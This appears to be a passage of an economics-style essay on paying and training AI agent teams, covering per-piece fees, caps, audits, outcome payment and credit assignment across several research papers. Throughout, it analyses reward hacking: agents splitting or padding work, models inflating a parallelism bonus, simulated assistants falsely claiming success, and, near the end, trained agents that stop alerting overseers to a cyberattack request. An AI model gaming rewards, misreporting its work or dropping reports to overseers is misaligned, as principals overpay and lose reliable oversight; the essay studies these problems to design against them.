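The paper's headline claim on mathematics compares the market's best result with a single agent's published score. The market's mean is 8 points below that score. For the science test, Qi and colleagues calculated the mean over several stages of training, including early ones. If they did the same for mathematics, the mean understates what the trained market can do, but choosing the best of several results overstates it. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute where some of the researchers work, reports the 57% without the mean.

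The financial and scientific tests had only 20 questions each, so each question was worth 5 points. The market's best result in science was four correct answers, compared with one for its rival. CloudCast is firmer evidence, because the market's average cost over three attempts was 28% lower than its rival's. On the chip problem, the market scored 39.3, about 9% better than a single agent with the same model.

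Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the market in the financial test.

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No altered copies of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

The auction made a difference of 4.5 points, or about one question. Replacing and rewriting agents mattered much more. On mathematics, multiplying the rent by ten lowered the mean to 41.8%, and raising or lowering the reward also lowered it by a few points. None of these experiments changed how newcomers get their money or added an idle agent to see whether the market would remove it.

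Running the market also takes extra computation, because every agent has to decide before each turn whether to wake up. With 14 agents, a turn can require 14 such decisions as well as the action. The principal pays for this computation, not the idle agents. John reports that the markets had 10 to 17 agents, and that the researchers still plan to compare them with a single stronger model on an equal computing budget.

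## Caps, measures of size and checks on the pieces

Most principals would rather repair a fee per piece than run a market in which agents buy their turns. The usual repairs limit how many pieces an agent can bill, how small they can be, or which ones count. We can test these repairs on the report from the first example, which has four genuine pieces that cost the agent $10 each. Every extra piece adds $2 of overhead. At a fee of $25 per piece, the agent raises its pay from $100 to $500 by handing in 20 pieces instead of four.

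### Limits on the number and size of pieces

A cap of four pieces would stop the splitting, but a principal who knew that every report has four genuine pieces could pay $100 per report instead. Usually the number varies. If some reports need ten pieces, the cap has to be ten, and an agent with a four-piece report can hand in ten, collect $250 and keep $198 instead of $60. Medicare's caps on units have the same weakness. The cap is still worthwhile because it cuts the overpayment from $400 to $150 and costs almost nothing to enforce.

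To accept every genuine piece, the principal has to set the minimum size no higher than the smallest one, just as a cap has to be no lower than the largest genuine number of pieces. If the four pieces have sizes 2.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the minimum can be at most 0.3. The agent can then cut the largest piece into eight and the next into two, and hand in 12 pieces for $300. A minimum of 1 would allow fewer cuts, but the agent would have to merge the three small pieces or pad them until they qualified.

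### Sharing a fixed budget

A fixed budget removes the reason to split tasks if one agent collects all of it, because the agent earns the same for 4 pieces as for 20. If several agents share the budget according to how many pieces each completes, an agent can still increase its share by splitting.

Suppose two agents share $200 in this way, and each has four genuine pieces. If neither splits, each receives $100 and keeps $60. The table shows what each keeps if one or both hand in 20 pieces instead.

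| | B hands in 4 pieces | B hands in 20 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| A hands in 4 pieces | A: $60, B: $60 | A: −$6.67, B: $94.67 |
| A hands in 20 pieces | A: $94.67, B: −$6.67 | A: $28, B: $28 |

A does better handing in 20 pieces than 4, whether B hands in 4 or 20. The same is true for B, so both split their work and each ends up with $28 instead of $60. The principal pays $200 in every case, so the budget limits the bill. But the agents now spend $64 on overhead that improves nothing, and the principal has 40 pieces to receive and file instead of 8.

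The agents wouldn't stop at 20. Against a rival with m pieces, an agent with n pieces keeps

200n/(n + m) − 40 − 2(n − 4),

which is highest when n = √(100m) − m. This is the calculation that gave the best amount of fake trading in a shared token pool. Neither agent can gain by changing its number once both hand in 25 pieces, and each then keeps $18.

Adding agents increases the waste, even if the budget grows with them. With k agents and a budget of $100 per agent, each agent settles at about 50(k − 1)/k pieces. Three agents would hand in about 33 pieces each and keep about $2 each. Four would hand in 37 or 38 each and lose about $7 each, so at least one of them would do better to turn the job down. Agents may therefore ask for more money or leave even when the budget comfortably covers honest work.

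Dividing the budget in proportion to the size of each piece would remove the gain from splitting, as it does for Bitcoin miners. The principal would then need a measure of size that agents can't inflate.

### A speed bonus with a ceiling

Designers of AI training often measure text or time, because software can count both automatically. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, trained a small language model to divide its reasoning on mathematics problems into threads that it writes at the same time. A correct answer earns 1 point. A correct answer also earns a speed bonus of

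min(0.5 × η, 0.2), where η = 1 − L_longest / L_total.

L_total is the number of tokens in the whole attempt. L_longest is the number of tokens on its longest path, which roughly determines how long a user waits.

The model can raise this bonus by working faster or by writing more. Suppose an attempt has 10,000 tokens and a longest path of 8,000, so η is 0.2 and the bonus is 0.1. Shortening the longest path to 6,000 while keeping the total at 10,000 doubles the bonus to 0.2. Adding 3,333 useless tokens in parallel threads, without changing the longest path, also doubles it. Short needless branches therefore raise the bonus under this formula, whereas they don't add to Kimi K2.5's count of critical steps.

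The designers limited what a model could gain by adding branches. A wrong answer earns no bonus, the bonus can't exceed a fifth of the reward for a correct answer, and an attempt can't exceed 40,000 tokens in total. Lian and colleagues say they saw no clear evidence that the model added redundant branches to inflate the bonus. They credit these limits and the earlier training on examples of sensibly divided solutions.

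Their averages support this. On six sets of test problems, η works out to between 0.12 and 0.20, so the typical bonus would have been at most 0.10, half the maximum. The model could have earned the rest by padding, but mostly didn't. It wrote 2% to 11% more tokens than a model that reasons in a single thread on five of the sets, and 21% fewer on the sixth. Some of the increase comes from the outlines that assign work to threads, and some from threads that repeat each other because they can't see each other's work.

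An earlier choice in the training method gave a much worse result. The method compares each attempt's score with the average for its problem, as Kimi K2.5's training does. In its standard form, it then divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. If every attempt is correct, only the bonuses differ. Suppose half the attempts earn a bonus of 0.08 and half earn 0.12. Each differs from the average by 0.02, which is also the standard deviation, so the adjusted scores are −1 and +1. Ignoring bonuses, a group split evenly between wrong and correct answers would get the same two scores. The division can therefore make speed count as much as correctness, even though the designers gave speed a small weight.

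The table compares the two versions on AIME24, a set of competition problems. The last column applies the bonus formula to the averages.

| Version | Accuracy | Total tokens | Longest path | Approximate bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the division | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 | 0.19 |
| Without it | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 | 0.10 |

With the division, the model earned close to the maximum bonus but was slower and less accurate. Padding would produce this pattern, although Lian and colleagues describe it only as favoring acceleration over correctness and don't say whether the extra text was redundant. The ceiling on the bonus didn't prevent it. Keeping the bonus small relative to the reward for a correct answer seems to have mattered more, but a routine step in the training method undid that.

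The researchers also describe redundant work under the final method. When asked how many zeros there are at the end of 42!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 42, the model opened two threads that largely repeated the same calculation, then two more to check the answer. The answer was correct, so an attempt like this would have earned a bonus in training.

### A threshold for parallel calls

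A principal can also cap the reward for delegation. ParaManager is an orchestrator that assigns work to other models and to tools such as a search engine. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, trained it on the sum of four rewards. A correct answer earns 1 point, and following the required format earns up to 1. The third reward gives half a point for averaging at least 1.25 calls per round and another half for using at least three different tools. The last, also worth up to 1 point, favors short attempts and cheap tools.

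Calls beyond the threshold earn nothing more. Five calls over four rounds reach the threshold, so an orchestrator that needs only one call per round gains by adding one needless call every four rounds, but has no reason to add more. The system also allows at most four calls per round and 12 rounds, or 48 calls in all.

The threshold limits needless calls, but the first few still earn large bonuses. ParaManager earns these bonuses whether or not its answer is right. If it follows the format and stays within its budgets, a wrong answer with enough parallel calls and three tools earns 3 points, the same as a correct answer with one tool and no parallel calls.

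The efficiency reward doesn't penalize the first few calls either. It subtracts about 0.06 points for each unit of tool cost above a target of 8, so an orchestrator that would otherwise use 4 units can add 4 units of needless calls without losing points.

After training, ParaManager spread its calls more evenly across tools. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as matching tools to sub-tasks, but a bonus for using three tools would also encourage an even spread. The evidence that parallel calls were useful is stronger. A version restricted to one call at a time averaged 66.5% across eight benchmarks, compared with 70.5% for the full system. On the mathematics problems, the full system used 18% more tokens but finished 20% sooner.

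Results like these show that a system with a limited bonus can work well, but not how many of its pieces were unnecessary, because an orchestrator can benefit from some calls and still make others it doesn't need. A report that no redundancy was apparent is also weaker evidence than a count, since a few percent of unnecessary branches would be easy to miss. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the limits, then remove branches from its attempts to see which answers change.

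### Audits and penalties

An audit can look for needless pieces instead of limiting all pieces. Let p be the fee for a piece and c its overhead. Suppose the principal audits each piece with probability q, and on finding a needless one withholds the fee and charges a penalty F. The agent's expected profit from a needless piece is

(1 − q)p − qF − c,

so audits deter it when q is greater than (p − c)/(p + F). With a fee of $25, overhead of $2 and no penalty, the principal would have to audit more than 92% of pieces. A $100 penalty lowers that to 18.4%.

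Larger penalties allow fewer audits but make mistakes more expensive. If the auditor wrongly rejects one in ten of the honest pieces it audits, an honest agent loses an average of $2.30 of its $15 profit per piece at the 18.4% audit rate.

Both figures hold only if the auditor can recognize a needless piece. But an auditor who opens only one of the report's 20 slices finds correct work. To detect the splitting, the auditor has to look at the slices together and judge how many the job needed, which is harder than checking a calculation.

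Collecting a penalty can also be difficult. If the operator of an outside agent abandons an account that owes $100 and opens another, the principal can withhold only what it hasn't yet paid. In training, developers can subtract any amount from a model's reward, but a heavy penalty for needless delegation could teach an orchestrator to stop delegating altogether.

### Making one job's pay depend on every piece

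The image-screening website in Bohren and Kravitz's example gives some images in each batch to a second worker and withholds pay for the whole batch if the two workers' answers differ on any of those images.

Batches work because a worker who skips one image risks the pay for all the others. Let π be the chance that a blind guess is right (95% in the example), q the chance that the site hires a second worker for an image, c the cost of looking at it, and J the number of images in a batch. Bohren and Kravitz show that the lowest wage per image that makes looking worthwhile is

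c / (1 − [(1 − q + 2qπ)/(1 + q)]^J).

The expression in square brackets is the chance that a blind guess on one image goes undetected, either because nobody else has the image or because the guess agrees with the other worker's answer. A guesser has to go undetected on every image in the batch, so the bracket is raised to the power J. The figures below use the value of q that minimizes the total cost. The last row exceeds the example site's batch limit of ten.

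| Images per batch | Chance of a second worker | Wage per image | Total cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 40 cents | 80 cents |
| 10 | 81% | 5.4 cents | 9.9 cents |
| 100 | 28% | 2.2 cents | 2.9 cents |

As batches grow, the total cost approaches the worker's 2-cent cost of looking. The site doesn't need separate inspectors because the workers check each other.

Comparing two agents' answers to the same sub-task is a good way to find out whether they did the work, but it doesn't test whether the work was necessary. Two careful agents given a needless sub-task return the same answer, and the site pays for it twice. The principal could instead ask two orchestrators to divide the same job and compare their plans. But honest orchestrators can reasonably divide a job differently, and two copies of a model trained on the same bonus would probably pad the job in similar ways.

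Comparing answers also depends on the workers being independent. If they all approve every piece without looking at it, their answers always match and they all get paid. People would have to agree to do this or come to expect it of each other, but copies of one model can give matching answers because they make the same mistakes.

The all-or-nothing rule punishes honest mistakes harshly, and the model assumes there are none. Suppose that careful workers misjudge 2% of images and the site duplicates every image in a batch of ten. In about a third of batches, at least one pair of answers will disagree, and a careful worker will lose the pay for the whole batch. Language models make enough errors for this to matter, so a principal would have to tolerate a few mismatches, which would also make it easier for guessers to get paid.

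### Audits of what agents claim

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested audits on a simulated assistant that reports whether it has completed each task. The main simulation gave it 3,000 tasks under each of four arrangements, with 20 runs of each.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | False share of claimed successes |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus, no checks | 54.4% | 33.3% |
| Bonus for every claimed success, no checks | 54.7% | 33.3% |
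| Bonus for verified successes | 63.2% | 14.8% |
| Full system, with checks chosen for each task | 81.1% | 11.5% |

We can learn little about real agents from these results, because Su set the rate of false claims with a formula. It makes false claims less likely as checking becomes stronger and as the task becomes easier to verify. The formula doesn't include the bonus, so an assistant with no bonus makes as many false claims as one with a bonus for each claim. Su assumed that audits deter false claims, so the simulation can't be evidence that they do.

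The value of an audit depends on what the principal counts as a cost. When Su removed the checks from the full system, the value of completed tasks per unit of resources rose by 14%, because checking had used resources. But when bonuses were counted as cash, removing the checks reduced the principal's net gain by 8.7%, because the principal paid for more false claims. Audits are therefore more valuable to a firm that pays an outside agent real money than to one that gives bonuses as computing credits.

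Su also recommends combining several independent checks. If three checks each catch half of all false claims, only one false claim in eight escapes all three. Su presents that fraction as an upper limit on the share of claimed successes that are false, but it limits only undetected false claims as a share of all the claims the agent made. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims, 10 of them true, and a single check catches half of the 90 false ones. Su's limit would be 50%, but the principal accepts 55 claims, and 45 of them, or 82%, are false.

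An experiment with two real language models found at most one false claim per 60 tasks, which left almost nothing to audit. The models worked on 60 tasks with answers that software could check, in four set-ups. In two of these, the instructions said that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. But the tasks were short and the models couldn't create more of them, so they had no opportunity to split or invent work.

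### Paying only for pieces that the result uses

The principal could wait for the finished report and pay only for the pieces that went into it. If the agent hands in the four genuine pieces and 16 on unrelated subjects, the principal still pays only $100, and the agent has wasted its overhead on the other 16. This rule would also have denied payment for the unrelated mathematics problems that models added to their answers. Medicare similarly pays for an add-on service only alongside the procedure it belongs to.

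However, if an agent splits a report into 20 slices, the finished report uses all 20 and the agent still collects $500. The rule therefore deters invented work but not splitting.

The principal also has to decide what counts as use. The tea protocol rewarded packages that other packages relied on, so spammers published packages that relied on their other packages. A principal can avoid this by tracing back from the finished task to the pieces it needed, so that use by a needless piece doesn't count.

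Even then, whoever assembles the result can include a needless piece. In ThreadWeaver's answer about 42!, one of the extra threads counted how many times 2 divides 42!, to confirm a point the model had made at the start. The model had labeled this step optional in its outline, but its conclusion relied on the result. An orchestrator that shares in the fees has even more reason to use everything its sub-agents produce.

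A stricter test, like the one SHARP uses to assign credit, is to remove each piece and see whether the result gets worse. This catches padding, but it also rejects double-checking and searches that rule something out. It doesn't catch essential work that has been split into slices, because removing any slice makes the result worse. A sub-agent that spends an hour finding that a supplier has no record of a sale may contribute nothing to the final report, and an agent that expects no pay for such work will avoid it.

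### Splitting until every part can be verified

Google DeepMind has proposed that agents keep dividing a task until each part can be verified. This helps with checking, because a principal who can't judge a finished analysis may still be able to confirm each source, formula and calculation in it. Errors are also easier to trace in small parts.

The rule makes the principal pay more, though, when the agent is paid per part. If a task has size W and the principal can verify only parts of size s or smaller, the agent must deliver at least W/s parts. At a fee of p per part, the principal pays at least pW/s. The report, which has size 4, costs $100 in total if the parts have size 1 and $500 if they have size 0.2. An agent that wants to split the task can now justify it by saying that smaller parts are easier to verify, and it often knows better than the principal how hard a part is to verify.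 It gains by writing in a way that makes large parts look impossible to check.

Splitting a task into more parts also creates more possible connections between them. Four parts form 6 possible pairs, while 20 form 190. Most pairs won't interact, but checking each part separately misses faults between those that do, such as the missing connections in the Lua interpreter.

The principal can keep the small parts for checking without paying for each one. As with the batches of images, it can inspect 20 parts and pay $100 for the whole report if they pass. But the agent then bears $32 of overhead and keeps $28 instead of $60, so it will prefer large parts that are hard to check. If the principal adds $2 for each extra part it asks for, the agent is back to $60 and has no reason to prefer more or fewer parts. The principal has to know the overhead fairly accurately, because if it pays $3 when an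 extra part costs the agent $2, the agent earns $1 from each extra part.

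## Paying only for the finished task

A principal can pay $100 for a finished report that passes inspection instead of paying for each piece. As noted earlier, an agent that cuts the report into 20 pieces would then keep $28 instead of $60.

If R is the payment for the finished task, an agent that uses n pieces for a job that needs m of them makes

R − K − c(n − m),

where K is the cost of the real work and c the overhead of an extra piece. One more piece changes the profit by −c, whereas under a fee per piece it changes it by p − c. The same holds for invented pieces, which cost something to produce and bring in no money. Two agents that pass forms back and forth still have only R to share, because payments between them cancel, as they do in a market where agents buy their turns. The principal needs no measure of size and no opinion on how many pieces the job should have.

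Agents still have a reason to add useful pieces. Suppose an agent earns $100 if the report passes, and a $2 check of the figures raises the chance of passing from 80% to 90%. The agent makes the check, even though it earns no fee, because its expected pay rises by $10. Outcome payment can still produce too few pieces, whereas a fee per piece tends to produce too many. If the report is worth $300 to the principal, the same increase is worth $30 to the principal, but the agent won't make a check that costs $15 to gain $10.

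### Conditions

All this depends on the principal being able to check the assembled result. Agents paid for the outcome are tempted to fool the final check instead of inflating the number of pieces, and an agent that succeeds gets the whole $100. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained teams of language-model agents on the total score of each task and had trouble with nearly all the publicly available training tasks they used. The exploits they list include leaked reference answers, solutions that agents could recover from the environment, and lookup tables.

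The agent also mustn't be able to multiply the task. A principal that pays $100 for every report anyone submits is still paying by the piece, though the pieces are larger. Agents then have a reason to submit extra reports, much as Medicare's episode prices leave hospitals a reason to add episodes. The principal therefore has to decide which reports it needs before anyone starts writing.

Finally, an agent's share of the payment must not depend on how many pieces it submits or names it uses. If the principal divides the $100 equally among everyone listed as a contributor, an agent can again earn more by adding false names. The simplest solution is to pay one contractor and let it hire the others. The contractor may pay its sub-agents by the piece, but it has good reason to refuse needless pieces because they come out of its own $100.

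### Why a team can't simply share the result

Dividing the payment is harder when the agents are independent and nobody can see how hard each one worked. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that no fixed rule that always divides the whole output among a team's members can give all of them a full incentive to work.

Suppose two agents write a report that is worth $100 if both are careless. Careful work costs an agent $30 and adds $50 to the report's value. Both should be careful, since the report is then worth $200 and the extra care costs $60. But if they split the value equally, a careful agent receives only $25 of the $50 it adds, less than the $30 it spends. So both are careless, and each ends up with $50 instead of $70.

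Other ways of dividing the value fail too. If either agent alone is careless, the report is worth $150, so its value can't be used to tell which one it was. To keep A careful, the rule must pay A at least $30 less for a $150 report than for a $200 report, and the same goes for B. Their combined pay must therefore drop by at least $60, but a rule that always pays out the full value can lower it by only $50.

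The general argument uses the same idea. Let sᵢ(x) be the pay of member i when the output is x. A member works until the last bit of effort costs as much as it adds to that member's own pay. For this to be the best level of effort for the team, the member's pay has to rise by a full dollar for each extra dollar of output, so the slope of sᵢ must be 1. The slopes of all the members' shares add up to 1, because together they receive exactly x. With two or more members, they can't all be 1. (This version assumes that output and pay change smoothly.)

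An outsider can solve the problem by keeping part of the output's value. Suppose this outsider, the principal, pays each agent $70 for a $200 report and nothing for a worse one. An agent that is careless now saves $30 but loses $70. If one agent is careless anyway, the report is worth $150 and the principal keeps all of it.

That solution creates two new problems. An agent that expects the other to be careless has no reason to be careful, because the payment is lost either way. The principal also keeps more money from a flawed report ($150) than from a good one ($60). Different payments would narrow that gap but not close it, because total pay has to rise by at least $60 when the value rises by $50. The principal is therefore always at least $10 better off if one agent falls short, so it shouldn't decide whether the report passes.

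The theorem doesn't apply to training, because a reward is only a number and the training process can give every agent the full score instead of dividing it. The process still has to identify which agents contributed to that score, which is hard to do from a single final result.

### Good work that others waste

When agents are paid only for the finished task, an agent can do its part well and receive nothing. Suppose four agents each write one piece of the report, each piece is sound 90% of the time, and the report passes only if all four pieces are sound. It then has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of passing.

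An agent paid $25 for each sound piece expects to earn $22.50. If it is paid $25 only when the whole report passes, it expects to earn $16.40, and its expected profit after $10 of costs drops from $12.50 to $6.40. The principal would have to offer about $34 to make up the difference. With 20 agents, the report passes 12% of the time, and the payment would have to be about $185 each.

The principal's average bill is the same as before, but each agent now has a small chance of a large payment. An operator with hundreds of jobs can average out the losses, but a small one may turn the work down. This is another reason to use a contractor, which can pay its sub-agents for each sound piece and take on the risk that the whole task isn't finished.

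When agents are rewarded only for the finished task, training may discourage everything they did in a failed attempt, including the good work.

### One result for thousands of decisions

The simplest training method adjusts every decision in an attempt by the same amount, the attempt's score minus the average score. If success scores 1, failure scores 0 and half of all attempts succeed, every decision in a successful attempt gets +0.5 and every decision in a failed one gets −0.5, no matter how good the decision was. Zhang argues that the longer the run, the harder it is to distinguish one decision's contribution from noise. This heuristic rests on a qualitative argument, and Zhang doesn't prove it or say how quickly the signal weakens.

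Detecting the effect of a single decision from final results alone can take many attempts. Suppose a decision raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%. To make that difference twice its standard error, a researcher would need about 20,000 attempts with the decision and 20,000 without it. If the decision raised the chance by 10 percentage points, about 200 of each would be enough. In a run of 1,500 steps, the length Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5, most single decisions probably matter very little.

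Giving every action in a run equal credit hides the few that matter a great deal. In Zhang's example, a message explaining why a plan won't work rescues a run of 1,500 steps but receives the same credit as routine chatter. Decisions to start a sub-agent are also hard to credit, because the record of a successful run doesn't show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded alone. Finding out requires other runs that reached the same point but didn't start a sub-agent.

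Outcome rewards may also leave a model using needless sub-agents, as annealing may have done with Kimi K2.5. The contractor loses $2 on each extra piece, but extra sub-agents don't lower a model's training score unless the score depends on time or computation.

Adding rewards for intermediate steps strengthens the signal, but Zhang notes that methods with many such rewards tend to report smaller gains over their own baselines than methods with few. Zhang suggests gaming as an explanation, but only as a hypothesis, since the studies used different tests.

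### Choosing who shares in the outcome

One way to make the training signal clearer is to reward only the final answer but control which sub-agents share in that reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Delegation to Coordination* for teams of agents that research hard questions on the web. An orchestrator starts up to 16 sub-agents, which search separately and each send back a short report. One model plays all the roles and is trained in all of them, whereas Kimi K2.5's sub-agents stay frozen.

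The team attempts each question four times. A correct final answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, with no reward for speed, brevity or delegation. Training compares each score with the average of the four and passes the result, called the advantage, directly to the orchestrator.

Before the sub-agents receive their share of the advantage, a second model reads their reports. It sees the correct answer, the assignment and the evidence the sub-agent found, but not the team's final answer. It labels each report helpful, neutral or harmful, and treats any label it is less than 80% confident in as neutral. The label determines whether the sub-agent receives its share. If two of the four attempts succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the sub-agents receive the following amounts before scaling.

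| Label of the report | Team's answer correct | Team's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

When an attempt fails, a helpful report isn't penalized but earns no reward. Sub-agents therefore can't accumulate reward from useful-looking reports while the team gets the answer wrong, as they could if they were rewarded for each completed piece. The method also divides each reward or penalty by the number of sub-agents that receive one, so splitting one good report into three doesn't increase the total.

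Two weaknesses remain. First, the label itself still affects the reward. Over one success and one failure, a report labeled helpful averages +0.5 and one labeled neutral averages 0, so training favors reports that the judge labels helpful, whether or not they help the team. Second, duplicated work counts as neutral, so in a successful attempt a needless report gets as much credit as a useful one. Both weaknesses follow from the formula, and Wu and colleagues don't report testing for either.

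They compared their method with two simpler kinds of outcome-only training on BrowseComp. All three started from a model that had already learned from worked examples. The last column gives a rough count of all the steps taken, calculated by multiplying critical steps by the reported speed-up.

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps | All steps, roughly |
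|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 | 540 |
| Then outcome reward, orchestrator only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 | 600 |
| Then outcome reward, shared by all | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 | 450 |
| Then outcome reward, filtered by label | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 | 420 |

Plain outcome rewards left the model slightly less accurate than at the start. Sharing them among all the agents also lowered the proportion of helpful reports, which fits the worry about weak credit. Filtering gave the best result in every column.

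The gains in accuracy are uncertain. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the filtered version scored only 1 point higher than the version it started from. Most of the improvement over the original model's 58.0% came from the worked examples.

The 24.5% drop in critical steps compared with shared credit is more striking. But the total number of steps fell by only about 7%, so most of the saving came from doing more work in parallel rather than doing less work. Even the filtered version began to take longer after about 50 updates, without a lasting gain in correct answers. That isn't surprising, because the reward didn't include speed.

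None of these versions rewarded sub-agents for each completed piece, so the experiment can't show whether outcome rewards work better than piece rewards. It does show that the way a team's reward reaches its members matters.

### One score for the whole team

Zarov and colleagues gave no individual credit. Their teams have a "CEO" agent that can hire up to eight specialists, all running the same model and talking over a shared message board. Everything the agents write in an attempt receives the same advantage, based on the team's total score.

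A deadline gives the agents a reason to divide work sensibly. Only points earned before time runs out count, so parallel work raises the score when it gets more done, and needless meetings lower it. But as with Moonshot's limit on critical steps, the deadline may not penalize a needless agent that works alongside the others without slowing them down. It also gives no extra reward to a team that finishes early.

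Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 tests rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, a team with eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 tests and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. When the single agent could write as much text as the team, it recovered about four-fifths of the gain, though it took around three times as long.

The agents also did more useful work that earned no separate reward. The share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. SHARP, which removes one worker at a time, would have given little credit for much of this checking, but a team that shares the final score benefits from every error it catches.

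Shared outcome rewards worked better here than in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, perhaps partly because of the amount of data. Wu and colleagues used 128 attempts for each update, while Zarov and colleagues used 3,200 at first and up to 14,400 later, and averaging over more attempts reduces noise. The models and tasks also differed, so this is only a guess. Zarov and colleagues doubt that equal credit alone will be enough for teams of hundreds.

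Their reward depends on team size as well as outcomes, though. Each task limits the number of specialists, and a team loses points for every position it leaves unfilled. This penalty makes the model practice working in teams, but it also makes each hire up to the limit worth a fixed number of points, whatever the specialist does. A CEO that needs two specialists but may hire eight has the same reason to over-hire as an orchestrator that gets a bonus for starting sub-agents. Team size is therefore weak evidence of how many agents the tasks needed.

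Outcome rewards had another drawback in simulated emergencies. In one, other agents pressed the team to join a cyberattack in order to pass an evaluation. The trained agents kept refusing, but they mostly stopped reporting it. At least one agent alerted the people in charge of the evaluation in 77% of runs at step 50, but in no more than 3% from step 150 on. Reports also fell sharply in a second scenario, while in a third they dropped and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded it, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, a principal that wants agents to do anything beyond the measured result has to measure that too.

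### A direct comparison on small puzzles

In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the same two-agent teams with and without rewards for sub-tasks. One agent wrote and ran code, and the other checked the output and chose the moves. The teams worked on small puzzles: Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto goals, a four-by-four Sudoku, and finding a path across a grid. One reward depended on solving the puzzle, and the other added points for each agent's own part.

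| Puzzle | Before training | Outcome reward | Outcome and sub-task rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16% | 93% | 96% |
| Sudoku | 72% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Path-finding | 71% | 89% | 93% |

(The first column uses the paper's main results, because its comparison table seems to swap the figures for Sokoban and Sudoku.)

Dropping the sub-task rewards lowered performance by at most 4 points, and nearly all of the improvement remained. The "outcome" version still gave one small reward for intermediate work, a point for each action in a valid format.

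The sub-task rewards had loopholes, but these agents had little chance to exploit them. In Sokoban, the code-writing agent's own reward was mostly for turns that left the boxes no farther from their goals, which would include turns that moved nothing. But a team had only four turns, and training compared alternative actions within the same turn, so extra turns brought no advantage. The agents also couldn't hire anyone. The comparison therefore measures what a principal loses by giving up sub-task rewards in short jobs, but not what it would gain by preventing padding. The loss could be larger in runs of a thousand steps, where one final score provides less information about each decision.

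In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained two agents separately on path-finding, then paired them. The pair solved 16% of the puzzles, compared with 96% for two agents trained as a team. The jointly trained agents also had sub-task rewards, so the difference comes from practicing together. Still, the result shows the risk of judging each part only on its own.

### Scoring unfinished work

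One way a principal can pay for partial progress without returning to a fee per piece is to score the whole job at whatever stage it has reached. Zarov and colleagues prefer tasks that allow this, because a team that runs out of time would otherwise score zero and the model would learn nothing. In their software tasks, for example, the score can be the share of tests that the current program passes. Agents whose program passes 60% of the tests earn the same whether they built it in 4 pieces or 40.

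Partial payment based on tests of the final result compensates an agent that completes most of the task and then fails. It works better for work that is useful when incomplete, such as a program missing one feature, than for work that isn't, such as a bridge. The principal also has to supply the tests, or agents could write easy ones.

### Advances against the final payment

The principal can also pay small advances and deduct them at the end. Suppose the report still costs $100, the agent receives an advance of *a* dollars for each accepted piece, and the principal subtracts all the advances from the last payment. If the report passes, the agent gets $100 in total, however many pieces it handed in.

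If the report fails, the agent keeps its advances. Let s be the chance that the report passes. An extra piece then changes the agent's expected profit by

(1 − s)a − c.

With an 80% chance of passing and $2 of overhead, each extra piece loses $1 if the advance is $5 and gains $1 if it is $15. Splitting loses money when the advance is below $10.

For an agent that never intends to finish, s is zero and the formula becomes a − c, the same as under an ordinary fee per piece. The principal should therefore limit total advances as well as the size of each one. If the total is limited to $20, the principal can't lose more than that to an agent that quits, although the same agent may come back under another name.

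Requiring the agent to repay its advances after a failure would eliminate the gain. Repayment is hard to enforce against an outside agent but easy in training, where the process can subtract the early rewards at the end of every attempt. Those rewards then guide the model but cancel out, as in the theorem by Ng and colleagues. Medicare's joint-replacement program similarly paid hospitals their usual fees and settled the total against a target at the end of the year.

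### Holding payment back

A principal that has already agreed on a fee per piece might withhold the fees until the whole report passes. This gives agents a reason to care about faults that appear only when someone assembles the pieces, like the missing connections in the Lua interpreter.

Delaying payment until the task is finished does much less to discourage splitting. At $25 per piece, an extra piece earns the agent $23 after overhead if the principal pays at once. If the principal waits, and the report has an 80% chance of passing, the expected gain is still $18. Delay discourages splitting only if the principal also fixes the total in advance.

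Delayed payment means the agent has to spend $40 on the report before it receives any money, and it has to trust the principal to pay. The principal can reduce the need for trust by depositing the $100 with a third party before work begins, with the shares already agreed and an independent verifier deciding when to release the money. If the report fails, a principal that keeps and uses it shouldn't get the full deposit back, because that would again give it a reason to find fault. The principal can either return the rejected work unused or pay for the part that passes.
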